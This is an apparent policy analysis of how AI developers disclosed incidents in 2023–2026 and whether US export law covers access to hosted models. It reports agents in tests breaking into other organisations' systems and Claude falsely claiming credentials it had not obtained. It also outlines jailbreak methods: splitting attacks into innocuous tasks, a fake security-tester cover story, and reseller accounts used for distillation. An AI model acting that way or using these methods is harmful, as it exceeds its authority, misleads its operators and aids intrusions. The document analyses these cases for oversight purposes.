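The law seldom requires developers to report intrusions or misuse of their models, so outsiders learn of these incidents mainly when a developer announces them or somebody talks to a journalist. Four dates help in judging how a developer handled an incident: when it happened, when the developer found it, when the developer told a government and when the public learned of it. A long gap between the incident and its discovery suggests poor monitoring. If the developer then waits to tell a government, officials have less time to warn other targets.

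| Incident | Happened | Developer found it | Developer told a government | Public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of OpenAI's internal messages | Early 2023 | By April 2023 | It did not tell the FBI | 4 July 2024, from the press |
| Espionage campaign using Claude | Start unknown | Mid-September 2025 | Apparently within ten days of finding it; exact date unknown | November 2025, from Anthropic |
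| Distillation of Claude by three Chinese firms | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 23 February 2026, from Anthropic |
| Distillation of OpenAI's models by DeepSeek | Unknown | Unknown | February 2026, to a congressional committee | February 2026 |
| Outsiders using Claude Mythos Preview | From 7 April 2026 | Unknown, but by 21 April | Unknown | 21 April 2026, from the press |
| Foreign telecom company using Mythos | By early June 2026 | Anthropic granted the access itself | Before 12 June 2026; exact date unknown | Mid-June 2026, from the press |
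| Suspected use of Mythos by a China-linked group | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; officials already suspected it | 13 June 2026, from the press |

Developers disclosed the espionage and the distillation themselves, while journalists first reported the other four incidents. Seven incidents are too few to prove much, but this split is unsurprising, because exposing a foreign spy ring shows that a developer's monitoring works, while admitting to an intrusion shows that its security failed.

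### OpenAI's 2023 breach

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The New York Times, which first reported the breach, said the hacker had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told staff and the board in April 2023 but not the public or the FBI.

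According to the newspaper, the executives' reasons were that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and that they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The first is a fair reason for not alarming customers, but the second is a poor reason for not telling the FBI, which is much better placed than an AI company to work out who a hacker is and whom they work for. If the executives had been wrong about the hacker, nobody outside the company could have corrected them for about fifteen months.

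### The outsiders who reached Claude Mythos Preview

The forum users who accessed Mythos Preview say they first did so on 7 April 2026, according to Tech Brew (2026). The Next Web reports that the group runs a private Discord channel for gathering information about unreleased models. Its members apparently guessed the model's web address from the pattern Anthropic had used for earlier models. They also had some inside help from a member who worked for an outside contractor, Fortune reported.

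The group showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, so there is little doubt that it had been using the model. It is less clear when Anthropic found out. The company said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access", which suggests that it learned of the access from Bloomberg's reporters, though it might have used the same cautious wording if it already knew. If it did learn from Bloomberg, its monitoring had missed two weeks of regular use of its most closely guarded model.

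Missing the unauthorised access would be partly understandable. The requests came through a vendor's environment that had a legitimate connection to Anthropic, and the group was reportedly not using the model for hacking, so monitoring for hacking would have found very little. But an intruder copying the model by distillation could have been just as hard to detect.

Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access had affected its own systems, but that statement does not cover which models the group could use. The breach may also have exposed other proprietary Anthropic models, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*. It is not known whether Anthropic told any government before the story came out. Tech Brew noted in its headline that the Discord group had got the model before CISA, the US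 cybersecurity agency.

### The telecom company and the "China-linked group"

Anthropic gave the telecom company access itself, so the case was not unauthorised access in the usual sense. On 2 June 2026 Anthropic announced that it had added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos*, citing the Washington Post, says that Anthropic had privately shown officials a list of 111 organisations it planned to add, then disclosed that roughly 50 others already had access. SBS Star's *South Korean Telecom Firm Suspected of Ties to China*, which draws on the same Post story, adds that officials had approved the 111 and that Anthropic took several days to name the other 50 or so.

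One of the additional organisations was a South Korean telecom company that officials believed had ties to China. Wired later identified it as SK Telecom, the country's largest wireless carrier, according to *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). The White House asked Anthropic to revoke the company's access, and Anthropic did so immediately.

The White House told Axios that it first threatened Anthropic with export controls during this episode. But a source close to Anthropic said the company had revoked the access without such a threat, and Wired's account agrees. The Post reported that officials were considering controls at the time, so they may have discussed the idea only among themselves and wrongly remember conveying it to the company.

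The public evidence against SK Telecom is thin. The White House told Axios that the company had "direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party". Tom's Hardware found in SK Telecom's annual report that the company employed seven people in China and earned about $1.9 million there in 2024. It also has a remaining investment, worth about $17 million, in an old joint venture with China Unicom, a state-owned carrier. Its parent, SK Group, has larger interests in China, where its affiliates have extensive semiconductor and energy holdings.

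But SK Group also owns the chipmaker SK hynix, which received access to Mythos in the same expansion, and Tom's Hardware mentions no demand to remove it. If officials were worried about SK Group, it is hard to see why they would object only to SK Telecom. They may have had intelligence that they could not publish. SK Telecom denies any link with China, and Anthropic named it as a local partner when opening an office in Seoul on 17 June.

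Reporters took several days to establish which company it was. The Asia Business Daily asked all three big Korean carriers for *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban*. LG Uplus, which uses equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, said it had never applied for Mythos, and KT said an internal review had found no such problem. While officials spoke anonymously and Anthropic did not name the company, LG Uplus and KT had to deny involvement even though neither was the company in question.

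Semafor's story of 13 June about a China-linked group may well describe the same event. Albergotti wrote that it was unclear which organisation had accessed Mythos, how it had done so or how the White House had found out. Gizmodo concluded that the Post's story had largely answered those questions, since Anthropic had given access to a company that the White House considered too close to China.

Several details support this reading. Both stories concern Mythos, a suspected Chinese connection and the reasons for the June order, and they came out within three days of each other. A source who heard about the carrier second-hand could easily have called it a "China-linked group".

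Anthropic replied that nobody had raised Chinese access in the talks about the jailbreak. That counts slightly against this theory, because officials had asked the company to cut off the carrier only days earlier, but the reply could still be literally true if they made the request in a separate conversation. The word "accessed" also sounds more like an intrusion than invited use.

The two stories are probably about the same event, but no official has confirmed this. If they are, there is no public evidence that anyone in China secretly used Mythos. If they are about separate events, a China-linked group gained access to a tightly restricted model, and neither the government nor Anthropic has told the public how.

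### The espionage campaign that Anthropic found in 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and considers it to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The initial targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

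The attackers wrote software that divided each attack into small technical tasks, each of which looked legitimate by itself, and passed them to several copies of Claude. The attackers also told Claude they worked for cybersecurity firms and that it was helping to test defences. Claude then mapped the target's network, looked for flaws and wrote code to exploit them, and a person decided whether to go ahead. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the person for two to ten minutes.

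Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Outsiders cannot check that figure, but at the busiest times Claude made several requests per second, much faster than anyone can type. The operators had to check its results because it sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work or presented public information as a discovery.

The cover story was a simple jailbreak, similar to the defensive framing that Amazon's researchers used on Fable 5 nine months later. Anthropic had improved its hacking classifiers after the espionage campaign. The two techniques differ, and nobody has shown that Amazon's unlocked nearly as much. But their similarity suggests that a developer can respond to one cover story and remain exposed to others like it.

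Anthropic found the campaign in mid-September 2025 and investigated for ten days, while banning accounts as it identified them, telling affected organisations "as appropriate" and working with authorities. It published its account in November, about two months after the discovery. That seems reasonably quick for a case with many victims, some of whom would have needed time to get the attackers out.

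Anthropic does not say when the attacks began, which is the most important date missing from its account. It writes that the sustained activity eventually triggered detection, and that the cover story had kept it hidden long enough for the campaign to start. Without a start date, readers cannot tell whether Claude's safeguards failed for days or for months.

Anthropic also left out which governments it told, the names of the victims and its evidence that the Chinese state was responsible. It had good reason to withhold the victims' names. Leaving out the evidence is harder to excuse, because accusing a government of espionage is serious and readers have only the company's word for it. Anthropic did not publish the internet addresses or other technical traces that would help a security team check its own network for the same attackers, though it may have given these privately to the industry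 partners it notified.

### Distillation by Chinese firms

Anthropic was more open about its evidence when it accused three Chinese firms of distillation in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It broke the 16 million exchanges down by company:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it was mainly trying to copy | Evidence Anthropic cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched its public product plans |
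| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding, computer use and vision | Metadata matching the public profiles of senior staff |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and politically safe replies | Metadata traced to specific researchers, shared payment methods and synchronised traffic |

DeepSeek is probably the best known of the three, but it accounts for under 1% of the 16 million exchanges, while MiniMax accounts for nearly four fifths. Citing the total in connection with DeepSeek alone is therefore misleading. Volume is an imperfect guide to how much a rival gained, however. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers and write out its reasoning step by step, and such data may be more useful per exchange than ordinary conversation.

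The accounts were hard to shut down because the firms bought access through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. The company says it recognised the campaigns because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of similar prompts, all focused on the same narrow ability.

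Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running and before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic must therefore have watched for some time instead of cutting MiniMax off at once, or tried to cut it off and failed. It gives no dates and does not explain why MiniMax still had access. Monitoring an intruder is a recognised way to gather evidence, but here it may also have let a competitor keep training its model.

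The accusations are open to doubt. Anthropic competes with all three firms, and it used the announcement to argue for the chip export controls it already supported. It also described its evidence but did not publish it. But Anthropic says other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms, and three US intelligence agencies have since made similar accusations against Chinese firms. None of the three accused firms had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the story.

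According to Just Security, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around OpenAI's access restrictions in order to harvest its models' answers. A congressional committee can hold hearings and draft laws, but it cannot investigate a crime or penalise a foreign company. Anthropic said it was sharing technical details with "relevant authorities", other laboratories and cloud providers, but did not name the authorities or say when it first contacted them.

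Anthropic again accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of distillation in September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. The publicity from the February accusations may not have deterred the two firms, but the September report covers activity from December 2025 onwards, so some of that activity may predate those accusations.

### What the regular threat reports count

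That September publication, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), follows reports in the same series from March, August and November 2025. It runs to 154 pages, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons*, and covers seven kinds of harm: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation. CyberScoop highlights a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations and a group of Chinese undergraduates producing exploits in large numbers.

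The Future of Life Institute, which compares AI companies' safety practices, listed eight OpenAI reports on misuse between February 2024 and October 2025. In 2025 they appeared every four months. In these reports, OpenAI names the groups behind particular operations and gives the number of accounts banned and operations shut down. For Google, the institute listed one comparable publication, from January 2025, on how scammers, state-aligned groups and others had tried to misuse its Gemini models.

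These reports are useful to people who defend computer systems because they describe methods that attackers have used. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), written by Anthropic staff, sorts a year of such cases using a standard catalogue of hacking techniques. The patterns cast doubt on judging how dangerous an attacker is by technical skill or by the number of techniques used. Security teams have long relied on both measures, so they can act on this finding.

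The reports are much less useful for judging how well a developer controls misuse, because they contain only cases that the developer noticed and chose to publish. A company that reports shutting down 40 operations may have caught nearly every operation or only one in ten. Companies with better monitoring will also tend to report more misuse than careless ones, so a regulator that treated the number of reported cases as a measure of danger would penalise the companies that monitor most closely.

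The distillation campaigns illustrate another weakness of counting banned accounts. If one reseller can run 20,000 accounts and replace each one it loses, a developer can ban thousands without ending a single operation. The length of time each operation ran before the developer stopped it would be more informative, but the developer would need to publish when the operation began.

The reports can also come late. Anthropic published the September report on the 10th, more than eight months after anything it had disrupted in December 2025. The delay matters less if officials and victims heard immediately. Anthropic says it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", but readers cannot tell from this which government heard about which case, or when.

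None of the seven categories covers intrusions into Anthropic itself. Readers would not expect a report on what customers do with Claude to explain how the Discord group reached Mythos Preview. After a serious security failure, most large software companies publish a separate account of what went wrong and what they changed. An AI developer could do the same for unauthorised access to a restricted model.

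### Developers that publish little

The Future of Life Institute's comparison found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI (now SpaceXAI) as of November 2025. OpenAI told the institute that it had internal plans, with staff on call and set thresholds for escalating a problem, but outsiders cannot check whether it follows plans they have not seen. California's SB 53 has since required large developers to publish how they respond to serious incidents, so this finding may now be out of date.

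Meta published quarterly reports about its social networks, including influence operations it had removed, but none about its frontier AI models. xAI stated a general aim of "public transparency" about how it managed risks but did not say whether it would publish cases of misuse. The institute also found no visible evidence that xAI systematically shared information about incidents with other companies. Meta had signed the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement, but the institute said it was unclear how members used the agreement.

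Meta cannot monitor downloaded copies of its open-weight models, so it has fewer cases to report, which partly excuses its silence. xAI has less of an excuse, because people use Grok largely through the company's own services.

The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba publish little about misuse, but rules adopted in 2023 require them to report unlawful content and users' misuse to the authorities. On paper, this duty to report to a government is broader than any American developer's. But the institute describes it as a system for controlling information and does not regard it as directly tied to catastrophic risks. The duty clearly covers users who generate banned political material, and the public would not normally hear about such reports.

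In its reply to the institute, Z.ai said that it could return a model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours and that it had a protocol for contacting government agencies within 24 hours about particular kinds of risk. These are the company's own claims, but they are more specific than anything the institute recorded from Meta or xAI.

### How quickly companies disclosed their own models' intrusions

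During tests in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic agents got into other organisations' systems without any user having misused them. The companies' disclosures are still a useful comparison because neither company could blame a foreign spy or a dishonest customer.

OpenAI disclosed its incidents in stages. In late September it added that its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (2026). Its chief executive described an "extensive and ongoing review" of the agents' internet use. OpenAI therefore told the public before it knew the full extent of the problem, whereas Anthropic published its account of the espionage campaign weeks after finishing a ten-day investigation.

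Publishing early lets affected organisations check their own systems, but the first account is likely to be incomplete. The EU's AI Office reportedly followed up with requests for information, so it evidently wanted more than the companies had volunteered.

A company also has less control over when an intrusion is disclosed if its own agent breaks into somebody's system, because the system's owner may notice, trace the intrusion and announce it first. When a human hacker uses a model and the developer doesn't disclose it, probably nobody else will reveal the model's part in the attack.

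## Whether giving someone access to a model is an export

The US order of 12 June 2026 relied on export law, so it could restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 only if giving someone access counted as an export. That is fairly easy to accept for Anthropic's foreign engineers, who work with the model itself. It is doubtful for a customer who types a question and gets an answer, and no court has decided the point.

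### How an is-informed letter works

American export rules work mainly through a published list. An exporter looks up its item and destination to see whether it needs a licence, and most commercial goods need none for most countries. BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, can also send one company an is-informed letter, which tells it privately that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement applies as soon as the letter arrives, and BIS does not have to publish it or ask for comments first.

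According to Just Security, BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, and public rules often follow. In August 2022, for example, BIS wrote to Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its best AI chips to China. Two months later, BIS published a rule for the whole industry.

The June letter was much broader. It required a licence before Anthropic exported either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", in the words News Times reprinted from Bloomberg. A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, or a company not incorporated in the United States. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* lists four kinds of act that the letter covered:

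- sending or taking a model out of the United States
- sending it from one foreign country to another
- transferring it within a foreign country
- releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States

Lawyers call the last of these a deemed export, because the law treats it as an export to that person's home country.

A letter can require a licence for an export, but it cannot make something an export if the regulations do not already treat it as one. Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models* quotes Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former adviser at the Commerce Department, as saying this letter was "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all". If it did not, Anthropic could lawfully have kept serving foreign customers, but few companies would risk criminal penalties to find out.

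### Interim controls on emerging technology

Lutnick cited two legal powers. One comes from section 4817 of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The section, as reproduced by FindLaw, requires the Commerce Secretary to control exports of certain emerging technologies. It also allows interim controls "such as by informing a person that a license is required", so Congress anticipated letters like this one.

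These controls, however, apply only to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". Under that subsection, several departments together identify technologies essential to national security, through a process that must include a period for public comment. BIS asked for comments on artificial intelligence as a candidate in November 2018, but nobody has pointed to a later decision that identified frontier models.

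The wording on "interim" controls is better read to mean that the departments first identify a technology and BIS then controls it by letter while it writes the full regulation. On that reading, the government skipped the identification step. The government could argue instead that interim controls exist for technology whose identification is still under way.

The process must also take into account how far foreign countries have developed the technology and whether a control would do much to limit its spread. Anthropic raised similar points in June when it argued that other models, one of them Chinese, could find the same flaws. Officials dismissed that argument by phone, but the statute requires them to consider it.

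Section 4817 also has a little-noticed limit. It forbids the Secretary to use this power on anything protected by section 1702(b), which keeps "informational materials", such as books and films, outside US economic sanctions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the export regulations as lacking this protection. That is true of the regulations in general, but section 4817 incorporates the protection by reference. In 2020 two federal courts relied on the same protection when they blocked restrictions on TikTok, and a chatbot's answers look at least as much like information as TikTok's videos do. But the protection has exceptions for some existing export controls, so it would not have decided the case by itself.

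### The military-intelligence rule

The other power is in the export regulations themselves. The section *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* lets BIS require a licence for "specific exports" when there is an unacceptable risk that a military intelligence service will end up using the item. This power applies to the services of China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia and Venezuela, and of heavily embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea.

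BIS can use this power without an interagency process or public comment, and the risk it describes is real. The rule names Russia's GRU, which would plainly like a model that can find several vulnerabilities and chain them into an attack. BIS would not have to show that the GRU planned to use the model on a weapon, because use by a listed service is enough.

A worldwide ban is much harder to justify. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the risk from foreign intelligence services has some factual basis, but calls a licence requirement for every foreign person, regardless of country, unprecedented. The government's best answer relies on the word "diversion". A user in Toronto could pass the model's output to somebody in Moscow, so BIS might say that it has to control access from Toronto too. However, an American user could do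 the same, as the R Street Institute observes, and the order did not restrict Americans. If a risk of diversion is enough to justify controls on a country with no known connection to the GRU, BIS could use this rule to control any item anywhere, and the list of countries would matter very little.

The rule also requires BIS to presume that it will refuse a licence. This makes sense for exports that may reach Chinese military intelligence, but it is odd when the recipient is a Canadian law firm or one of Anthropic's own engineers.

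Both powers depend on someone exporting an item. With a hosted model, the item could be the weights, an answer the model gives, or the use of the running model. The law treats these possibilities quite differently. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor and former Justice Department adviser, distinguished them three days after the order.

### An employee handling weights in San Francisco

Suppose a Canadian engineer at Anthropic's San Francisco office copies a model's weights to a test server. Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to her counts as an export to Canada, even though she and the server are both in California.

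In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) calls model weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls because they are the technology itself. According to the Harvard Law Review, too, access to weights is probably a release of technology.

The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, the machine-readable form in which a program runs. Weights resemble object code in some ways, since they are numbers that no human can usefully read, so a company could argue that giving a colleague the file teaches her nothing about how to build a model. But BIS classified the weights of the most advanced closed models as technology in January 2025, when the Biden administration issued its AI Diffusion Rule. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. No listed control then applied to Anthropic's weights, so the engineer needed a licence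 only because of the June letter.

A control of this kind can easily defeat its purpose. Rozenshtein warned that it might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the bypass. According to Mayer Brown, Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff on 26 June, but only for Mythos 5, the version with few safeguards. For the next four days, those employees apparently still needed a licence to work on the version with many safeguards.

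### An answer containing exploit code

If someone abroad jailbreaks Fable 5 and obtains working code for breaking into a widely used email server, the model's weights stay in the United States, but the code leaves the country.

The Export Control Reform Act defines technology as information "necessary" to develop, produce or use an item. Rozenshtein suggests that this arguably covers a model's answers when they help someone build or use hacking tools that export rules already control. BIS's control list does include technology for developing "intrusion software", meaning software that gets around a computer's defences, with exceptions for disclosing a vulnerability or responding to an attack.

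Under this theory, the purpose of an answer and its novelty would both matter. If the user were reporting the email flaw to the company that makes the server, the exception for disclosure might apply. If the model had repeated an exploit already on a public website, the information would count as published and fall outside the regulations. The case for requiring a licence would be strongest for an exploit of a previously unknown flaw. Amazon's researchers had used catalogued flaws and flaws they had planted themselves, so their results are weak evidence that Fable 5 was exporting such exploits.

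It is also unclear who the exporter would be. In a 2009 opinion on cloud computing, BIS reasoned that a company renting out computing power does not export whatever its customers produce with it. A developer could similarly argue that the jailbreaker exported the code. BIS could reply that Anthropic's model wrote the code, which a company renting out servers does not do for its customers.

The greater problem for the government is that the June letter did not mention outputs. It named the two models, as Harvard Law Review points out, but no controlled item that their answers would help someone make. Most of what the models write has nothing to do with hacking. Rozenshtein writes that to justify banning all foreign use because of some possible answers, the Commerce Department would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to stop the dangerous ones. The two sides disagreed about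 whether the safeguards were too weak, and the government has not published its evidence.

### A user in Toronto sending a prompt

A lawyer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to summarise a contract. A server in Virginia runs the model and sends her the summary. The summary has left the United States, but it is not controlled technology, and she has not received the model. Her access is therefore an export only if using the model from abroad counts as one.

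BIS has long taken the opposite view of cloud software. According to Mayer Brown, which cites three advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS does not treat remote use as an export unless technology or source code is transferred. The opinions are still on BIS's website, and companies across the industry rely on them. Advisory opinions are not regulations, and BIS could change its position, but a company that had read these opinions on 11 June would have had good reason to think it could serve users in Toronto without a licence.

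The definition of "release" supports the same conclusion. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that letting a foreign person see an item is a release only if it reveals the underlying technology, and that "theoretical or potential access" is not enough. The lawyer does not see the model's weights, source code or design. Harvard Law Review calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat her exchange as a release of the model.

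The definition of a release matters even more for a foreign national living in Chicago, because nothing leaves the country when he uses the model. The government could rely only on the deemed-export rule, which requires a release of technology or source code. If chatting with Fable 5 releases neither, BIS had no power to stop him from using it.

The exclusion for object code is also most useful in his case. A skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from object code to something like the source code, but BIS still does not treat handing object code to a foreigner in Chicago as a deemed export. Harvard Law Review infers that the chance of learning about a model from its answers should not make access to it a deemed export either. This is a good argument for the man in Chicago, but it helps the Toronto lawyer less, because the exclusion applies only to deemed exports. Sending object code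 to Canada is an ordinary export, so her better argument is that nobody sent her any code.

### Why publication would protect open models better

The regulations do not cover software that its maker has published. According to Harvard Law Review, this exclusion could plausibly apply to Anthropic's Fable 5 because it was available to the general public.

The argument that a hosted model counts as published software seems weak. Software is published when people can obtain it without restrictions on passing it on. Anthropic let the public use Fable 5 under its terms of service but never let anyone have a copy.

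The exception works much better for open-weight models, because anyone can download and share their weights. Export law is therefore weakest for the models whose safeguards are easiest to remove. BIS can send a letter about a hosted model with extensive safeguards, but it would struggle to apply the same rules to an open-weight model after a hacking group has downloaded it and removed its refusals.

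### What the Remote Access Security Act implies

In January 2026, five months before the order, the House of Representatives passed a bill to let BIS control remote access. The vote was 369 to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill went to the Senate's banking committee and was still pending when Mayer Brown wrote about it on 30 June.

The House debate printed in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) makes it harder for the government to argue that remote access is already an export. Mike Lawler, the bill's sponsor, told the House that under current law "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items". The bill would repeatedly add "remote access" to the 2018 Act alongside exports, reexports and transfers within a country, which would be unnecessary if exports already included it.

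A court would probably give this some weight but not treat it as decisive. Members of Congress in 2026 cannot say with authority what their predecessors meant in 2018, and legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt. Lawler's colleague Gabe Amo said only that existing laws do not "explicitly" cover remote access. The Senate sponsors used the same word in *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from Sen. McCormick's office. The House debate was also mainly about Chinese companies renting American chips in foreign data centres.

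If the bill became law, it could cover both the lawyer in Toronto and the man in Chicago. Its text refers simply to "a foreign person" who uses a network to reach an item located somewhere else, although one supporter told the House that it concerned people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China. The Commerce Secretary would first have to determine that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Even then, a developer could argue that its model is not an "item", because the bill would not settle that question.

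### The case for the order

The government's supporters can point to the breadth of existing export law, which for decades has covered software, source code and unpublished technical data as well as physical goods. Joseph Hoefer, a government relations strategist, makes this point in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026). The Act's definition of technology includes information "in tangible or intangible form". The regulations also list "models" among the forms of technology, although Mayer Brown notes that the word has been there since at least 1996 and cannot have referred to chatbots.

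A broad definition helps the government show that a model is technology. The weaker part of its case is that the Toronto lawyer received the model, which the definition does not show.

Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, gives the government a stronger argument that access to a model is an export. Anthropic itself has complained about rivals doing this with Claude. If MiniMax can copy part of Claude through 13 million exchanges, the government could argue that Anthropic has transferred technology to China, just as it would have by mailing a hard drive there.

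That seems to describe the harm correctly, and it may be the best argument for treating some use as an export. But the argument depends on how much someone uses the model and who they are. Even a few thousand contract summaries reveal almost nothing about how to build Fable 5. A rule based on distillation could cover bulk use by rival developers, or by companies linked to particular governments, without covering ordinary customers. The June letter made no such distinction. The government would also have to explain why BIS tolerates the risk that someone will reverse-engineer object code.

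Officials can also say that they had no time for an ordinary regulation, which takes months, because an adversary might have had what it wanted by then. Hoefer writes that "you can't un-export a capability once it has proliferated". He contrasts controlling a model only when it adds to what adversaries can already do with controlling any model that has a dangerous ability, whatever else is on the market. The second approach is easier to apply quickly, because officials need to test only one model instead of surveying every model in the world.

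Urgency is a good reason to use a letter instead of a regulation, and perhaps to act before all the evidence is in, but it cannot make something an export. It also becomes a weaker reason each week the letter stays in force. BIS had another provision that fits a hosted service better. *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021), the BIS rule that created the military-intelligence controls, also restricts what Americans may do to support foreign military intelligence, even when they don't export an item. BIS could use that restriction to stop Anthropic from knowingly serving the GRU, but not to cut off Toronto, which may be why Lutnick did not cite it.

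Under the current rules, the order was probably lawful as applied to Anthropic's foreign engineers if BIS had a valid basis for controlling the weights. It might have been lawful as applied to certain answers if Lutnick had identified them. The critics have the stronger argument about ordinary use, which made up nearly all of Fable 5's traffic.

### Kessler's testimony and the House members' questions

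Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's BIS, defended the letter in July at a budget hearing of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. S&P Global (2026) reports that he said no interagency review had taken place and that none was required. Licence applications go to the State, Defense and Energy departments, he said, but is-informed letters do not necessarily follow the same process.

Kessler's answer is sufficient for the military-intelligence rule, which BIS can apply alone. Lutnick's other legal ground, section 4817, requires several departments to have identified the technology first. Unless they had done so earlier, Kessler's answer suggests that this step was missing.

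Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic member of the committee, asked Kessler about the report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the alarm. Kessler would not confirm or deny it. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said of the letter, adding that officials had evaluated how risky it would be to let the model spread. When Jayapal asked whether BIS had done this analysis itself, he said that was the job of CAISI, the department's AI testing centre. He did not say what CAISI had found, so officials have not responded to Anthropic's claim that CAISI's researchers thought highly of the original safeguards.

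Kessler spoke more openly about the letter's effect on other companies. Ami Bera, a Democrat from California, asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily. Kessler said that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the executive order's process. That process is formally voluntary, but Kessler's answer gives developers a strong reason to follow it.

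Members had put some of these questions in writing a month earlier. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans sent Lutnick twelve questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026). They asked whether the department had followed the process in section 4817, what facts supported a risk of military-intelligence use, whether other models had the same ability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the requirement lifted. They asked for a reply by 26 June, but no reply has been made public.

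Officials have since partly answered a few of the questions. Kessler's testimony covered the interagency review. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick cited "appropriate safeguards" as a reason for relaxing the control on Mythos 5, but did not explain what made them appropriate. The questions about evidence and about other companies' models remain open, and a developer would most need those answers to know whether it might face a similar control.

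### What happened to Legion's lawsuit

Anthropic negotiated, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, challenged the order in federal court in Washington on 23 June. Legion is an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5. It had employees in Canada, according to Mayer Brown, so its situation was close to the Toronto example. Legion claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also invoked the protection for informational materials. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion wanted the judge to cancel the order and planned to ask for an injunction against enforcing it in the meantime.

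Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, before the court had ruled. Legion then dropped the case, as its lawyers report in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so *Legion LegalTech v. United States* set no precedent.

The next challenger would face some of the same obstacles. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most of BIS's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging federal agencies. A plaintiff would have to argue that BIS had exceeded its powers altogether or violated the Constitution. A court could hear the claim that access is not an export, because it is a claim that BIS exceeded its powers. But judges are reluctant to second-guess national security decisions at short notice. The government can also end a case by withdrawing the letter, as it did here, and send another one later.

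### Whether BIS has since made a general rule

As of early December 2026, BIS has published no general rule on access to AI models. The rule on remote access it issued in November concerns advanced chips and servers, although the title of the announcement (BIS, 2026) refers to access to "American Super Intelligence Technology". The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

The rule took effect on 19 November. Its main provision requires a licence for advanced chips that will go into data centres providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia receives no hardware, but somebody had to export the chips to Malaysia, and BIS can require a licence for that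 shipment. The rule can therefore limit remote use without classifying it as an export.

BIS cannot do the same with a model that stays on servers in Virginia, because nobody ships anything. The November rule is also mild evidence that BIS still distinguishes exporting an item from letting a foreigner use it. If BIS were confident that remote use was already an export, it would not have needed to regulate through the hardware.

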